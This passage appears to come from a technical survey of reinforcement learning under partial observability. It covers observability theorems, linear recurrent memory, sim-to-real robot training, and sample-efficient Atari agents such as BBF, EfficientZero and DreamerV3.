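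Gathering information can also conflict with earning reward, as in the Tiger problem, where the agent loses reward each time it listens. In Chen and colleagues' hardest examples, the actions that reveal the state never earn reward, and the total reward lost over $T$ episodes grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$. If every observation is informative, the loss can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million episodes, ignoring other factors, these rates give losses of 10,000 and 1,000.

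### Why a short window can be enough

Informative observations also reduce how far back an agent needs to look. Suppose two observers use the 90% sensor on a hidden state that doesn't change. The first has seen the whole history and puts the probability that the state is good at 90%. The second has just arrived and puts it at 50%. After one "good" reading their beliefs are 98.8% and 90%, after two they are 99.9% and 98.8%, and after three they differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, even though the second observer never saw the earlier history.

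Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, proved that this happens on average in every problem that meets a condition close to Liu and colleagues'. Any two distributions over hidden states must produce observation distributions that differ by at least $\gamma$ times as much. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the discount factor.) If the newcomer starts from a uniform belief and watches for $t$ steps, the expected difference between the two beliefs, added up over all $S$ states, is at most

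$$(1 - \gamma^4)^t\, S$$

A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has $\gamma = 1/2$. With 12 hidden states, by the formula, the difference falls below 0.01 after 110 steps, or 11 seconds for the warehouse robot. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it takes about 71,000 steps, or about two hours. A second bound in the paper grows only as $1/\gamma^2$ and is better for weak sensors.

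The theorem makes no assumption about how the state changes, which matters because engineers can often add a sensor to a machine but can rarely change its physics. It implies that a policy that sees only a window of recent observations and actions can come close to the best possible one. Golowich and colleagues gave an algorithm that computes such a policy from a known model in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

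A follow-up, *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022), deals with unknown models. It treats each possible window as a state of an ordinary MDP and estimates the transitions from experience. Exploration is difficult because the learner can't tell which hidden states it has visited. The algorithm therefore looks for a small set of policies whose observation distributions can be combined to give those of any other policy. A random mixture of these policies reaches every hidden state that the agent can reach with reasonable probability. The method needs more samples than Liu and colleagues' method, but it avoids having to choose the most promising model, a step for which their method has no practical procedure.

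With four actions and four observations, even a ten-step window can take $16^{10}$ values, the same as the number of sequences in the 20-step lock.

The condition also fails in the tasks where memory matters most. In the T-maze, the corridor after the signal looks the same whichever way the goal lies, so $\gamma$ is zero and no short window is guaranteed to be enough. The theorem explains why a few frames are enough for a ball whose position is always on the screen, but it doesn't apply to an instruction that appeared once at the start of an order.

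### Seeing the hidden state during training

Some agents can see the hidden state while they learn. A simulator tracks every variable, and a laboratory robot can carry better sensors than the deployed version. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) formalizes this setting. The agent may use the true state to choose its actions during training, but the goal is still to find the best policy based only on observations and past actions, because the agent will have nothing else once deployed.

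For the noise-free lock, this reduces the number of attempts from hundreds of billions to the 60 failures counted above, and the resulting list of actions works just as well when the state is hidden. More generally, a learner that records the true state next to each observation can estimate the transition and emission probabilities by counting. It needs no revealing condition, and for small problems the number of samples is polynomial.

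The learner must then plan with the estimated model, which can still take enormous computation. It also can't simply copy the best policy of an agent that sees the state. In the Tiger problem, such an agent opens the right door at once and never listens, so a learner that copies it wouldn't learn to listen. Any method that trains a "student" policy to imitate a better-informed "teacher" runs this kind of risk.

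### How a linear memory can track a hidden state

State-space models update their memory linearly, while Bayes' rule for the belief state is nonlinear. Their good results in partially observable tasks were therefore something of a puzzle. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, resolve part of it by taking logarithms. If the memory $w$ holds the logarithm of an unnormalised belief, multiplying by the probability of an observation becomes addition:

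$$w_k = \log\!\big(T e^{w_{k-1}}\big) + \log \Pr(o_k \mid \text{each state})$$

Here $T$ is the matrix of transition probabilities. The second term can come from the nonlinear layer that processes each input before it reaches the memory. The first term is the obstacle to a linear update, because the logarithm of a sum isn't a sum of logarithms. But if every state leads to exactly one other state, and no two states lead to the same one, $T$ only reorders the entries of $w$. The first term becomes $Tw_{k-1}$, and the update is linear and exact.

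The Tiger problem is the simplest example of this because the tiger stays where it is until the agent opens a door. If listening is 85% accurate, each sound from the left adds $\log(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$ to the log-odds that the tiger is on the left. Starting from even odds, two such sounds add 3.47, which gives odds of 32 to 1, or a probability of 97%.

Real transitions are rarely fully predictable. If the state occasionally makes an unexpected jump, a memory that adds up evidence forever will hold on to the old state for too long. For this case, Zhao and colleagues analyse a linear memory that gradually forgets:

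$$w_k = (1 - \delta)\, P\, w_{k-1} + \delta \log \Pr(o_k \mid \text{each state})$$

$P$ describes the usual, predictable movement and $\delta$ sets the speed of forgetting. They proved that if unexpected jumps have a small probability $q$ and $\delta$ is chosen to match, the memory's long-run rate of errors about the current state shrinks in proportion to $q \log(1/q)$, as does the exact belief state's. The proof assumes that every observation is possible in every state the system keeps returning to, and that those states can be told apart over a full cycle of the usual movement.

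In a simulated test, two states normally swap at every step and a sensor is right 90% of the time. The forgetting memory's error fell towards zero as jumps became rarer, while a filter that uses only the latest reading is wrong 10% of the time however rare they are. For jumps once in 250 steps, one of the settings in the test gives $\delta \approx 0.13$, so the weight of a reading halves about every five steps, which is again a short memory. Only the exact result for predictable transitions covers long recall, and Zhao and colleagues list the passive T-maze among the tasks of this type.

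They also trained agents on a game with 12 positions on a ring and four beacons. The agent moves one or two positions in either direction, overshoots or slips with a probability of 5% each, and observes only which beacon seems strongest. Agents that received the exact belief state scored best. Agents with the forgetting memory, a linear memory built from the game's true probabilities, learned quickly and did nearly as well. Agents with a standard S5 layer, which had to learn its linear memory from scratch, scored slightly lower than both, even with 256 memory entries instead of 12.

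### Images, neural networks and conditions nobody measures

Most of these theorems assume a short list of possible observations. An 84 by 84 greyscale image with 256 shades can take $256^{7056}$ values, a number with about 17,000 digits. The bound on episodes is proportional to the number of possible observations, so for a camera it is too large to be useful. Chen and colleagues proved that some dependence on this number is unavoidable without further assumptions about the problem.

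Theorists have tried two such assumptions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' algorithm needs a number of episodes that doesn't depend on the number of observations, but it requires predictable transitions and an optimal value that depends only on the current observation and action, so nothing that matters to the decision is hidden. *Reinforcement Learning from Partial Observation* (Cai, Yang and Wang, 2022) allows hidden state, with infinitely many states and observations. Its bound depends instead on the number of basis functions, a fixed set of distributions that the learner can mix to build all the others. The learner has to know these functions in advance. For camera images, finding them would be much of what a neural network does in training.

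The theorems also reveal little about how neural networks learn. Liu and colleagues note that a straightforward version of their algorithm would have to search a list of candidate models whose length grows exponentially with $HS^2A + HSO$. That quantity is already 400 for the small lock with a sensor, so no one could run this version on a robot. Agents used in practice adjust a network's weights by gradient descent, and none of these results guarantees that this will find a good policy.

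These conditions are hard to check. Computing $\alpha$ requires the probability of every observation in every hidden state, and nobody has those probabilities for a worn motor or a patient's mood. None of these papers estimates $\alpha$ or $\gamma$ for a real system, although Liu and colleagues' algorithm needs $\alpha$ as an input.

Even a measured $\alpha$ could be misleading, because it doesn't take the reward into account. Suppose a model of the warehouse includes whether a light is on in an office upstairs, and the robot's sensors never reveal it. Then $\alpha$ is zero and the guarantee no longer applies, even though the light doesn't make the robot's task any harder.

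## Training in simulators, 2017 to 2026

A simulator can generate samples quickly and give the learner access to the hidden state. From 2017, robotics researchers combined these advantages in a method that is now standard, in which an agent does all or nearly all of its practice in simulation and the finished policy then runs on the real machine. These agents still need many samples, often billions, but collecting them takes hours instead of years.

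Moving a policy from the simulator to the real machine, known as sim-to-real transfer, is the difficult part. Every simulator gets friction, motor strength and delays somewhat wrong, and a policy can learn to exploit those errors, much as a policy trained inside a learned model can exploit that model's errors.

### Randomising the physics

Domain randomisation trains the agent in many different versions of the simulator, in the hope that the real world will look like one more version. The differences can be visual, such as textures and lighting, or physical. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, varied the physics for a robot arm that had to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomised 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the puck's friction and the table's height. The policy $\pi$ maximises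 its average return over the whole range of settings:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid \pi, \mu}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\Big]$$

Here $\mu$ is one setting of the parameters, $\rho$ is the distribution the program draws $\mu$ from, and $\tau$ is an episode played under that setting.

Most of the parameters stay fixed throughout an episode, and the policy never observes them, so randomisation turns an MDP into a POMDP. If the puck leaves the gripper at half a metre per second, it slides 13 centimetres when the friction coefficient is 0.1 and less than 3 when it is 0.5, while the target has a radius of 7 centimetres. A single observation gives the puck's position and velocity but not its friction. A policy with memory can infer the friction from how quickly the puck slowed after the first push, and adjust the second.

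Peng and colleagues compared an LSTM policy with policies that had less memory or none. Each trained on about 100 million simulated samples, which took eight hours on 100 processor cores and would have taken a real arm 46 days.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, randomised physics | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last 8 steps, randomised physics | 87% | 70% | 20 |
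| No memory, randomised physics | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, fixed physics | 51% | 0% | 10 |

These results clearly show that randomisation helped, but the LSTM's benefit on the real arm is less certain, because a gap of about 20 points could be chance with so few trials. Varying the delay between actions and adding sensor noise during training mattered most. The LSTM policy's success rate on the real arm fell to 29% when Peng and colleagues kept the delay fixed, and to 25% when they left out the noise.

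The alternative to randomising the simulator's physics is to measure the real robot carefully. *Sim2Real Transfer for Reinforcement Learning without Dynamics Randomization* (2020) describes an industrial arm that worked poorly with its first policy from simulation. The researchers ran scripted movements on the arm, tuned the simulator until its movements matched, and then transferred a policy trained without randomisation. This policy learned much faster and performed better in the end. Randomisation is therefore most useful for properties that are hard to measure or that change.

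### The Rubik's cube hand

The largest test of randomisation was OpenAI's robot hand, which Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained to solve a Rubik's cube in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). An ordinary solver program chose the moves, so the policy only had to carry them out with five fingers without dropping the cube.

Choosing the ranges by hand had been laborious, so the team automated it:

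1. Training starts in a single simulated environment, set to values measured on the real hand.
2. In some episodes, the program sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and records how well the policy does.
3. If the average result at that edge is above an upper threshold, the program widens the range. If it is below a lower threshold, the program narrows it.
4. In the other episodes, the program draws all parameters at random from their current ranges.

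The policy had an LSTM with 1,024 units. Over several months, it gathered about 13,000 years of simulated experience on 920 computers with 32 processor cores each. At 12.5 decisions a second, that is about five trillion samples.

For the test, the hand had to scramble a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one. The sequence had 43 steps, consisting of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. Each policy had ten attempts. If the hand was still succeeding at step 43, the attempt continued to a maximum of 50.

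| Training | How the system sensed the cube's faces | Average steps completed | First half (15 turns) | Whole sequence (26 turns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, 2 weeks | sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, 2 weeks | sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months | sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months | cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

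Almost all scrambled cubes need fewer than 26 turns, which is the hardest case. Still, the best policy failed at the full 26-turn sequence eight times out of ten, and it depended on a cube with built-in sensors.

The experiment also gives direct evidence that the LSTM inferred hidden physics. In simulation, flips became about 1.6 seconds faster during a trial, settling at about four seconds each. When the team erased the LSTM's state partway through, flips slowed and then sped up again. Akkaya and colleagues also trained a small network to predict from the LSTM's state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was no better than chance at the start of a trial but rose above 80% within ten seconds. Accuracy for the cube's mass reached only 50–60%, perhaps because the hand flipped the cube so slowly that its weight mattered little.

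### A critic that sees more than the policy

Randomisation makes the agent's task harder, since it has to infer the physics as well as act. Privileged training makes it easier by letting the learner use the simulator's hidden state. The first widely used form was the asymmetric actor-critic, which Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, introduced for robot arms that work from camera images. Training works as follows:

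1. At every step, the simulator stores both the camera image and the full state, such as the positions and velocities of the arm and the block.
2. The critic learns values from the full state. This is faster than learning them from images, because the state is a short list of numbers.
3. The actor, which is the policy, receives only images, and training adjusts it towards actions that the critic values highly.
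4. The critic is no longer needed once training ends, so only the actor runs on the robot.

Giving the critic privileged inputs, meaning simulator information that the policy does not receive, improved learning on three simulated tasks. With randomised textures, lighting and camera positions in simulation, the policies also transferred to a real arm that picked up, pushed and moved blocks. Critics with privileged inputs were also used to train a robot arm to push a puck and a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube.

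*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) argues that Pinto and colleagues' tasks were almost fully observable, because each image showed the whole workspace with almost nothing blocked from view. When information is missing, a critic that sees only the state can mislead the actor, because the value of a situation depends on what the agent has found out so far.

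In the Tiger problem, for example, listening does not move the tiger. A critic given only the tiger's position therefore assigns the same value before and after the sound, and counts listening only as a loss of 1. Suppose listening is 65% accurate and the agent has heard the tiger four more times behind one door than behind the other. Opening the door with fewer sounds then earns 1.5 on average, so one-step updates from this critic favour opening it, although listening once more is better. The 2021 paper's remedy is to give the critic the agent's history as well as the state.

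### Teachers and students

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) used privileged information to train a four-legged robot called ANYmal. The robot walked without cameras, sensing only its own joints and body movements. In the simulator, a policy trained on these inputs with ordinary reinforcement learning couldn't climb a slope or cross a step.

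Lee and colleagues split the training into two stages. First, a teacher policy learned by reinforcement learning with full information, including the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the contact forces and the friction. The student policy then learned to imitate the teacher from the robot's own sensors, using the last two seconds of readings. Its training minimised

$$(\bar a - a)^2 + (\bar l - l)^2$$

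where $\bar a$ and $a$ are the teacher's and student's actions. The vector $\bar l$ is the teacher network's internal summary of the terrain, and $l$ is the student's estimate of it. During this stage the student controlled the simulated robot while the teacher supplied the correct action for each situation the student got into. Learning only from the teacher's own walks would have taught the student nothing about recovering from its own mistakes.

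The student was trained by supervised learning, with a target at every time step, so it could learn what to remember without relying on reward. Its memory helped most on terrain with steps and when the robot was pushed. When a sideways force pushed the simulated robot for five seconds, the student with two seconds of memory strayed 35.5% less than one that saw only the latest reading. On real ground, the robot responded to a trapped foot by lifting it higher on the next stride, although nobody had programmed this reflex.

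The training terrain was all rigid, yet the policy worked on mud, snow, rubble and thick vegetation. It controlled two robots through four 60-minute missions without failure in an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The robot was still blind, and Lee and colleagues note that it would walk off a cliff if commanded to.

In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) kept the teacher's policy and replaced only the information it couldn't have on the real robot. In the first phase, an encoder compressed 17 privileged numbers, such as payload, friction and motor strength, into eight, and a policy learned to walk using those eight. In the second phase, another network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of the robot's states and actions. The phases took 1.2 billion and 80 million simulated steps, which ran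 in 27 hours on a desktop computer. A real robot taking 100 steps a second would need about five months to take as many.

In simulated tests with changing physics, RMA succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 76.2% for a policy that received the true eight numbers. A policy trained with randomisation alone reached 62.4%, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to the cautious gait it learned to cope with every setting at once. Estimating the 17 original numbers gave a success rate of only 56.5%. Different combinations of physical parameters can have the same effect on the robot, so distinguishing them is often impossible and unnecessary.

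RMA controlled a real 12-kilogram robot on sand, mud and hiking trails without a failure. It succeeded in 70% of trials on stairs along a trail and 80% on piles of cement and pebbles. The robot could also carry a load equal to its own weight. The indoor tests had only five trials each.

### Swift and the use of a little real data

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that competed against three human champions on a real track with seven gates. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, or 15 of 25 in all. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time.

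Swift's designers did not randomise the drone's physics. They corrected the simulator with a small amount of real data:

1. A policy trained in simulation on 100 million samples, which took 50 minutes.
2. This policy flew the real drone three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while an external motion-capture system gave it an accurate position. The onboard sensors recorded their own, less accurate estimates.
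3. Gaussian processes, the method that PILCO used, modelled the errors in the onboard estimates of position, velocity and orientation. A simpler method, which averages the five most similar recorded cases, modelled the gap between simulated and real acceleration.
4. The team added both models to the simulator, and the policy trained on another 20 million samples.

The sensor errors were partly random, and a Gaussian process can generate new errors of the same kind to train the policy on. The errors in acceleration were largely repeatable, so they needed a different model. In simulated tests with realistic sensor noise or aerodynamics, a conventional controller following a precomputed path, a policy trained without the corrections and a policy trained with randomised physics all failed to finish a lap. Swift's policy finished in every setting.

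Swift's policy has no memory. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy readings, combines camera and motion-sensor data into one estimate of the drone's position. The filter takes the place of a memory module, but engineers designed it by hand, using a map of the gates.

The correction also limited Swift to its track. Swift relied on the same lighting as in training, could not recover from a crash and did not account for its opponent. Four of its ten losses came from hitting the other drone and four from hitting a gate. But it reacted within 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot.

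| System | Simulated samples | Real data used in training | Memory | Real-world result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck-pushing arm (2017) | 100 million | none | LSTM | 89% of 28 trials |
| Rubik's cube hand (2019) | about 5 trillion | measurements of the hand | LSTM | 2 of 10 full sequences |
| RMA (2021) | 1.28 billion | none | last 0.5 seconds | 70–100%, depending on terrain |
| Swift (2023) | 120 million | 50 seconds of flight | Kalman filter | 15 of 25 races |

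Training the hand took about 40,000 times as many samples as training the drone. A flying drone touches nothing, while the hand constantly makes and breaks contact with a cube that has moving parts. The hand's policy also had to work across a much wider range of simulated physics.

### What a student cannot copy

As the Tiger problem showed, a student that copies a better-informed teacher may never learn to gather information. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates this with an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it. The student sees only a short distance, so both directions look the same from the middle. The teacher goes left in half of the training episodes and right in the other half, so the student learns to pick a direction at random at every step.

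If each end is 100 steps away and the student sees 10 steps ahead, this random walk takes 8,100 steps on average to bring an end into view. The sensible plan is to walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, which reaches the goal in 190 steps on average. The student never learns this plan because the teacher never needs to search.

According to *RAIL* (2026), this gap does not arise if, once the student's observation is known, the teacher's extra information makes no difference to the teacher's action. Walking robots come close to meeting this condition if the student's history counts as part of its observation. Each footstep reveals something about the ground, so the student gets the information it needs without the kind of detour the corridor requires.

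Researchers have tried to close the gap in several ways:

- **Changing the teacher.** *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) trains the two together and reduces the teacher's reward when its actions differ from the student's. In the corridor, a large enough penalty would favour a teacher that always tries the same end first, which the student can copy.
- **Imitating selectively.** The 2020 corridor paper reduces the weight on imitation wherever the student can't reproduce the teacher's actions, and lets reward guide it there.
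- **Withdrawing the information gradually.** The policy starts with the privileged inputs, and training fades them out or hides them more and more often. The agent learns basic skills early, but it still has to discover how to search once searching becomes worthwhile.
- **Replacing the teacher with a planner.** Amiri, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *PriPG-RL*, used a planner with an approximate physical model and privileged state to guide a learner with incomplete observations. The resulting policy steered a real four-legged robot through obstacles.

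A learner that has only recordings of an expert and no reward signal needs some other reason to explore. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024), the designer provides one by specifying in advance roughly how large the penalty for exploring is.

Training without a teacher can also work better. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation of a privileged teacher with ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated walking tasks. Imitation took less computation, but which method did better depended on how randomly the hidden state changed. The paper also found that the best teacher to imitate is not always the one that performs best with full information.

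### Which robots made it out of the simulator

By 2026, transferring a walking policy from simulation to a laboratory floor was no longer a demanding test. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), policies from all three training methods compared walked on a real humanoid without further training, even where the floor was uneven and slippery. But on a gym mat six centimetres thick, every policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation fell, while every policy trained with the paper's new method crossed it. The new method disturbs the robot's joint torques during training in ways that depend on the robot's state, so it can imitate errors that no setting of the simulator's parameters would produce.

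Simulated data has also begun to help humanoids with tasks that combine walking and handling objects. *Zero-HLM* (2026) reports that a pretrained robot policy fine-tuned on 800 simulated examples coped with a wider range of starting positions and table locations than one fine-tuned on 100 real demonstrations. The comparison tested simulated training data, not reinforcement learning.

Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, graded systems by how close they had come to real-world use, from level 0, tested only in simulation, to level 5, used in commercial products. The more mature systems, at levels 3 and 4, were mostly trained in simulation and then run on real robots without further learning. This worked best for walking and navigation, where the physics is fairly stable and easy to simulate. Companies including ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston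 Dynamics have built learned walking controllers into their four-legged robots.

Training in simulators worked less well for handling objects. Skills transferred to physical robots for tasks such as grasping and assembly, where designers could write a detailed reward in advance, but less well for picking up and placing varied objects. For those tasks, researchers increasingly turned to human demonstrations and to learning on the physical robot. Successes were rarest for robots that work with people, because nobody can simulate people accurately and training with real people is slow and risky.

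The learned policies in the successful systems also left much of the planning to other components. A solver planned the cube's moves, a map gave Swift the order of the gates, and a human operator or a separate navigation program told ANYmal which way to walk.

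## Learning more from each sample, 2018 to 2026

Parallel simulators make samples easy to collect, but they don't reduce the number an agent needs. Without a good simulator, an agent has to learn more from each real sample. It can train on its stored samples many more times than DQN did, or it can learn a model of the environment and practise inside it, as PILCO did on a task whose state was four numbers. Since 2019 researchers have tried both approaches on the same benchmark, where agents learn from screen images and get about two hours of play per game.

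### Two hours per game

The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. A step lasts four frames, so at 60 frames a second the budget is 111 minutes per game, about as long as DeepMind's professional tester practised each one. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that the 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory. The benchmark excludes *Montezuma's Revenge*, where DQN scored zero.

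To compare games with different scoring systems, researchers convert each result to a human-normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random policy's score}}{\text{human's score} - \text{random policy's score}}$$

Human-normalized scores assign 0 to a random policy and 1 to the professional tester. In Breakout, random play scored 1.7 and the tester scored 30.5, so an agent's raw score of 370.6 becomes 12.8. In Alien, random play scored 228 and the tester scored 7,128, so the same agent's 1,173 becomes 0.14. A single game like Breakout can raise the average across all 26 games, so researchers usually report the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the top and bottom quarters of runs across all games and averages the rest.

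The benchmark grew out of *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), which introduced an agent called SimPLe. SimPLe repeats three steps:

1. It plays the real game for a while and stores the samples.
2. It trains a network to predict the next frame and the reward from the last few frames and the action.
3. It trains a policy inside this predicted game, in short rollouts that start from real frames, so that prediction errors have little time to build up.

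After 100,000 steps, SimPLe outperformed both Rainbow, the improved version of DQN, and PPO, a popular on-policy algorithm, even when they had twice as much real experience. In a few games it learned more than ten times as fast.

Much of this advantage had little to do with the model. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) modified Rainbow, which had been set up for hundreds of millions of frames, to update its network more often. The modified Rainbow did about as well as SimPLe. SimPLe made almost four times as many updates as the modified Rainbow in its policy training alone, and its full version took more than three weeks to train on two hours of play.

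### The replay ratio

The replay ratio is the number of network updates per new sample. DQN's is 0.25, or one update for every four steps. Over 100,000 steps that allows only 25,000 updates, during which DQN's target network changes twice. An agent on this schedule has hardly begun to learn by the end of its two hours of play, although its replay buffer may already hold the information it needs.

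With a higher ratio, the agent trains on each sample in the buffer more often. At eight updates per sample, with 32 samples drawn for each update, it trains on each sample about 256 times on average, compared with eight for DQN. But for years, raising the ratio beyond one or two made agents perform worse unless researchers took extra precautions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to several causes in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*.

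One problem with making more updates per sample is that Q-learning tends to overestimate values. Its target uses the highest estimate among the next actions, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is 1 three-quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. With more updates per sample, the network repeatedly learns from such targets before new experience can correct them.

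Chen and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that starts with a reward. Suppose action $a$ in state $s$ brings a reward and leads to state $s'$. The two states look alike, so raising the estimate for $a$ in $s$ also raises it in $s'$. The target for $s$ then tends to use $a$ again as the best next action, which raises the estimate further. If the agent trains on this one sample repeatedly, the estimate approaches $r/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times the reward at $\gamma = 0.99$, regardless of the action's true value. In Alien, they found that the best next action in the targets matched the previous action unusually often.

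The other main cause is loss of plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning as its data change. An agent's early data come from a poor policy, and a network that trains on them hundreds of times can fit them so closely that it adapts badly to later data. In some networks, a large share of the units also stop responding to any input. Chen and colleagues measured one symptom by dividing the largest weight in a layer by the weight at the 99th percentile. This ratio grew during training as a few weights became much larger than the rest, and it grew faster at four updates per sample than at one.

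### Resets, regularisation and larger networks

The simplest way to restore lost plasticity is to reset part of the network. In 2022 Nikishin and colleagues periodically set the final layers of DQN-style agents back to random weights. They kept the replay buffer, so the network could quickly relearn from everything the agent had seen, including the better data from later in training. D'Oro and colleagues then also moved the image-processing layers 20% of the way towards random weights, which let them raise the replay ratio to 16 without losing performance. Their agent, SR-SPR, reached an IQM of 0.631.

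Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) built on SR-SPR in *Bigger, Better, Faster*. Their agent, BBF, was the first model-free agent to pass an IQM of 1 on the benchmark. It scored 1.045 with eight updates per sample. The main changes were:

- **A larger network.** BBF uses a 15-layer network with layers four times the usual width. SR-SPR's performance collapsed when its network grew this much.
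- **Stronger resets.** Every 40,000 updates, the program moves the image layers halfway towards random weights and resets the later layers completely. At eight updates per sample, this happens about every five and a half minutes of play.
- **Weight decay.** Training constantly pulls the weights towards zero, which limits overfitting. The benefit grows with the replay ratio.
- **A changing horizon.** After each reset, the target adds up ten real rewards before it relies on an estimate, and this number falls to three over the next 10,000 updates. Long sums carry rewards back quickly, while short ones are more accurate in the end. The discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997 on the same schedule.

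BBF also kept an auxiliary task from SR-SPR, in which the network predicts its own internal representation of future frames. This lets the network learn from every sample, even one that contains no reward, and removing the task substantially lowered the score. Murphy ranks the larger network as most important, followed by the extra updates and the resets.

BBF's designers had tuned it on the same 26 games, so they also tested it on 29 others, randomly repeating the previous action a quarter of the time. The new games were harder for every agent, but on both sets BBF roughly matched DQN trained on 500 times as much data. Most of BBF's design choices helped even more on the new games.

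A bigger network doesn't always help. When Feigenbaum and colleagues made BBF about five times larger by widening its layers, its IQM fell from 0.84 to 0.72. (The starting score is below 1.045 because these runs used two updates per sample to save computation.) They then divided the same number of weights among five separate BBF networks and averaged their value estimates, which reduces the noise that causes overestimation. This ensemble scored 0.96 and took about eight times as much computation as one BBF, partly because each network's target is calculated using estimates from all five. The widened network took 14 times as much. Chen and colleagues combined an ensemble with resets that apply only to layers whose weights have become lopsided, and reached 1.070.

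Researchers in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as joint torques, came to similar conclusions. BRO, which Nauman and colleagues published in 2024, greatly enlarged the critic and kept it stable with layer normalisation, weight decay and resets. Normalisation keeps the signals inside the network within a fixed range, so value estimates are less likely to grow far too large on unfamiliar actions. With a million samples, BRO became the first model-free agent to learn near-optimal policies for simulated humanoids and dogs, and it beat the leading algorithms across 40 tasks.

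SimBa, from the same year, built the safeguards into the architecture. It rescales every input using running averages, normalises the network's features, and gives each block a direct path from input to output. Added to existing algorithms, it matched or beat the best methods on 51 tasks without a very high replay ratio. A million samples is a thirtieth of what D4PG and DMPO used in 2020, but these agents read joint positions and velocities directly, so the figure doesn't include the samples needed to learn from images.

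### Searching in a learned model

EfficientZero, a model-based agent that Ye and colleagues published in 2021, was the first agent to reach human level on Atari 100k. It is based on DeepMind's MuZero. While SimPLe predicts whole images, MuZero learns three functions that work with a compact internal state. The first turns the screen into that state, the second predicts the next state and the reward for a given action, and the third estimates the state's value and gives a probability for each action.

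To choose a move, the agent runs a tree search. It uses the model to simulate many sequences of actions, favouring actions that look good or that it has rarely tried, and averages the results at each branch. The search usually finds a better move than the network alone would. Training then moves the network towards the search's choices, which improves later searches.

MuZero learns its model only from rewards, values and the search's choices, which provide too little signal in two hours of play. EfficientZero also trains the model's predicted internal state to match the one the network computes from the actual next frame. Schwarzer and colleagues note that this objective is extremely similar to BBF's auxiliary task. EfficientZero also repeats the search on stored samples with the latest model, which keeps their training targets up to date.

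EfficientZero scored an IQM of 1.020 and beat the human tester in 14 of 26 games, against 12 for BBF. BBF's IQM was 0.025 higher, but this gap means little because EfficientZero's score comes from only three runs per game, compared with 50 for BBF. The main difference is the computing power they used. EfficientZero trained for about 8.5 hours on 512 CPU cores and four GPUs, whereas BBF needed 10 hours on one core and half a GPU.

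### DreamerV3, part by part

The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, don't search when they act. They train a policy in imagined rollouts, as SimPLe did, but predict a compact internal state instead of images. DreamerV3 (2023) uses one set of training settings for more than 150 tasks. Its world model, a recurrent state-space model, has a memory $h_t$ and a description $z_t$ of the current moment:

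$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

- The sequence model $f$ is a recurrent network of the GRU type. It updates the memory from the previous memory, description and action.
- The encoder $q$ combines the memory with the new observation to produce $z_t$, a set of discrete codes.
- The dynamics predictor $p$ guesses $z_t$ from the memory alone, before the observation arrives. It outputs probabilities, so it can represent several possible outcomes.
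- A decoder reconstructs the image from $h_t$ and $z_t$, and two smaller networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Observations to Events* that almost all modern world models contain these parts, although many replace the recurrent network with a transformer.

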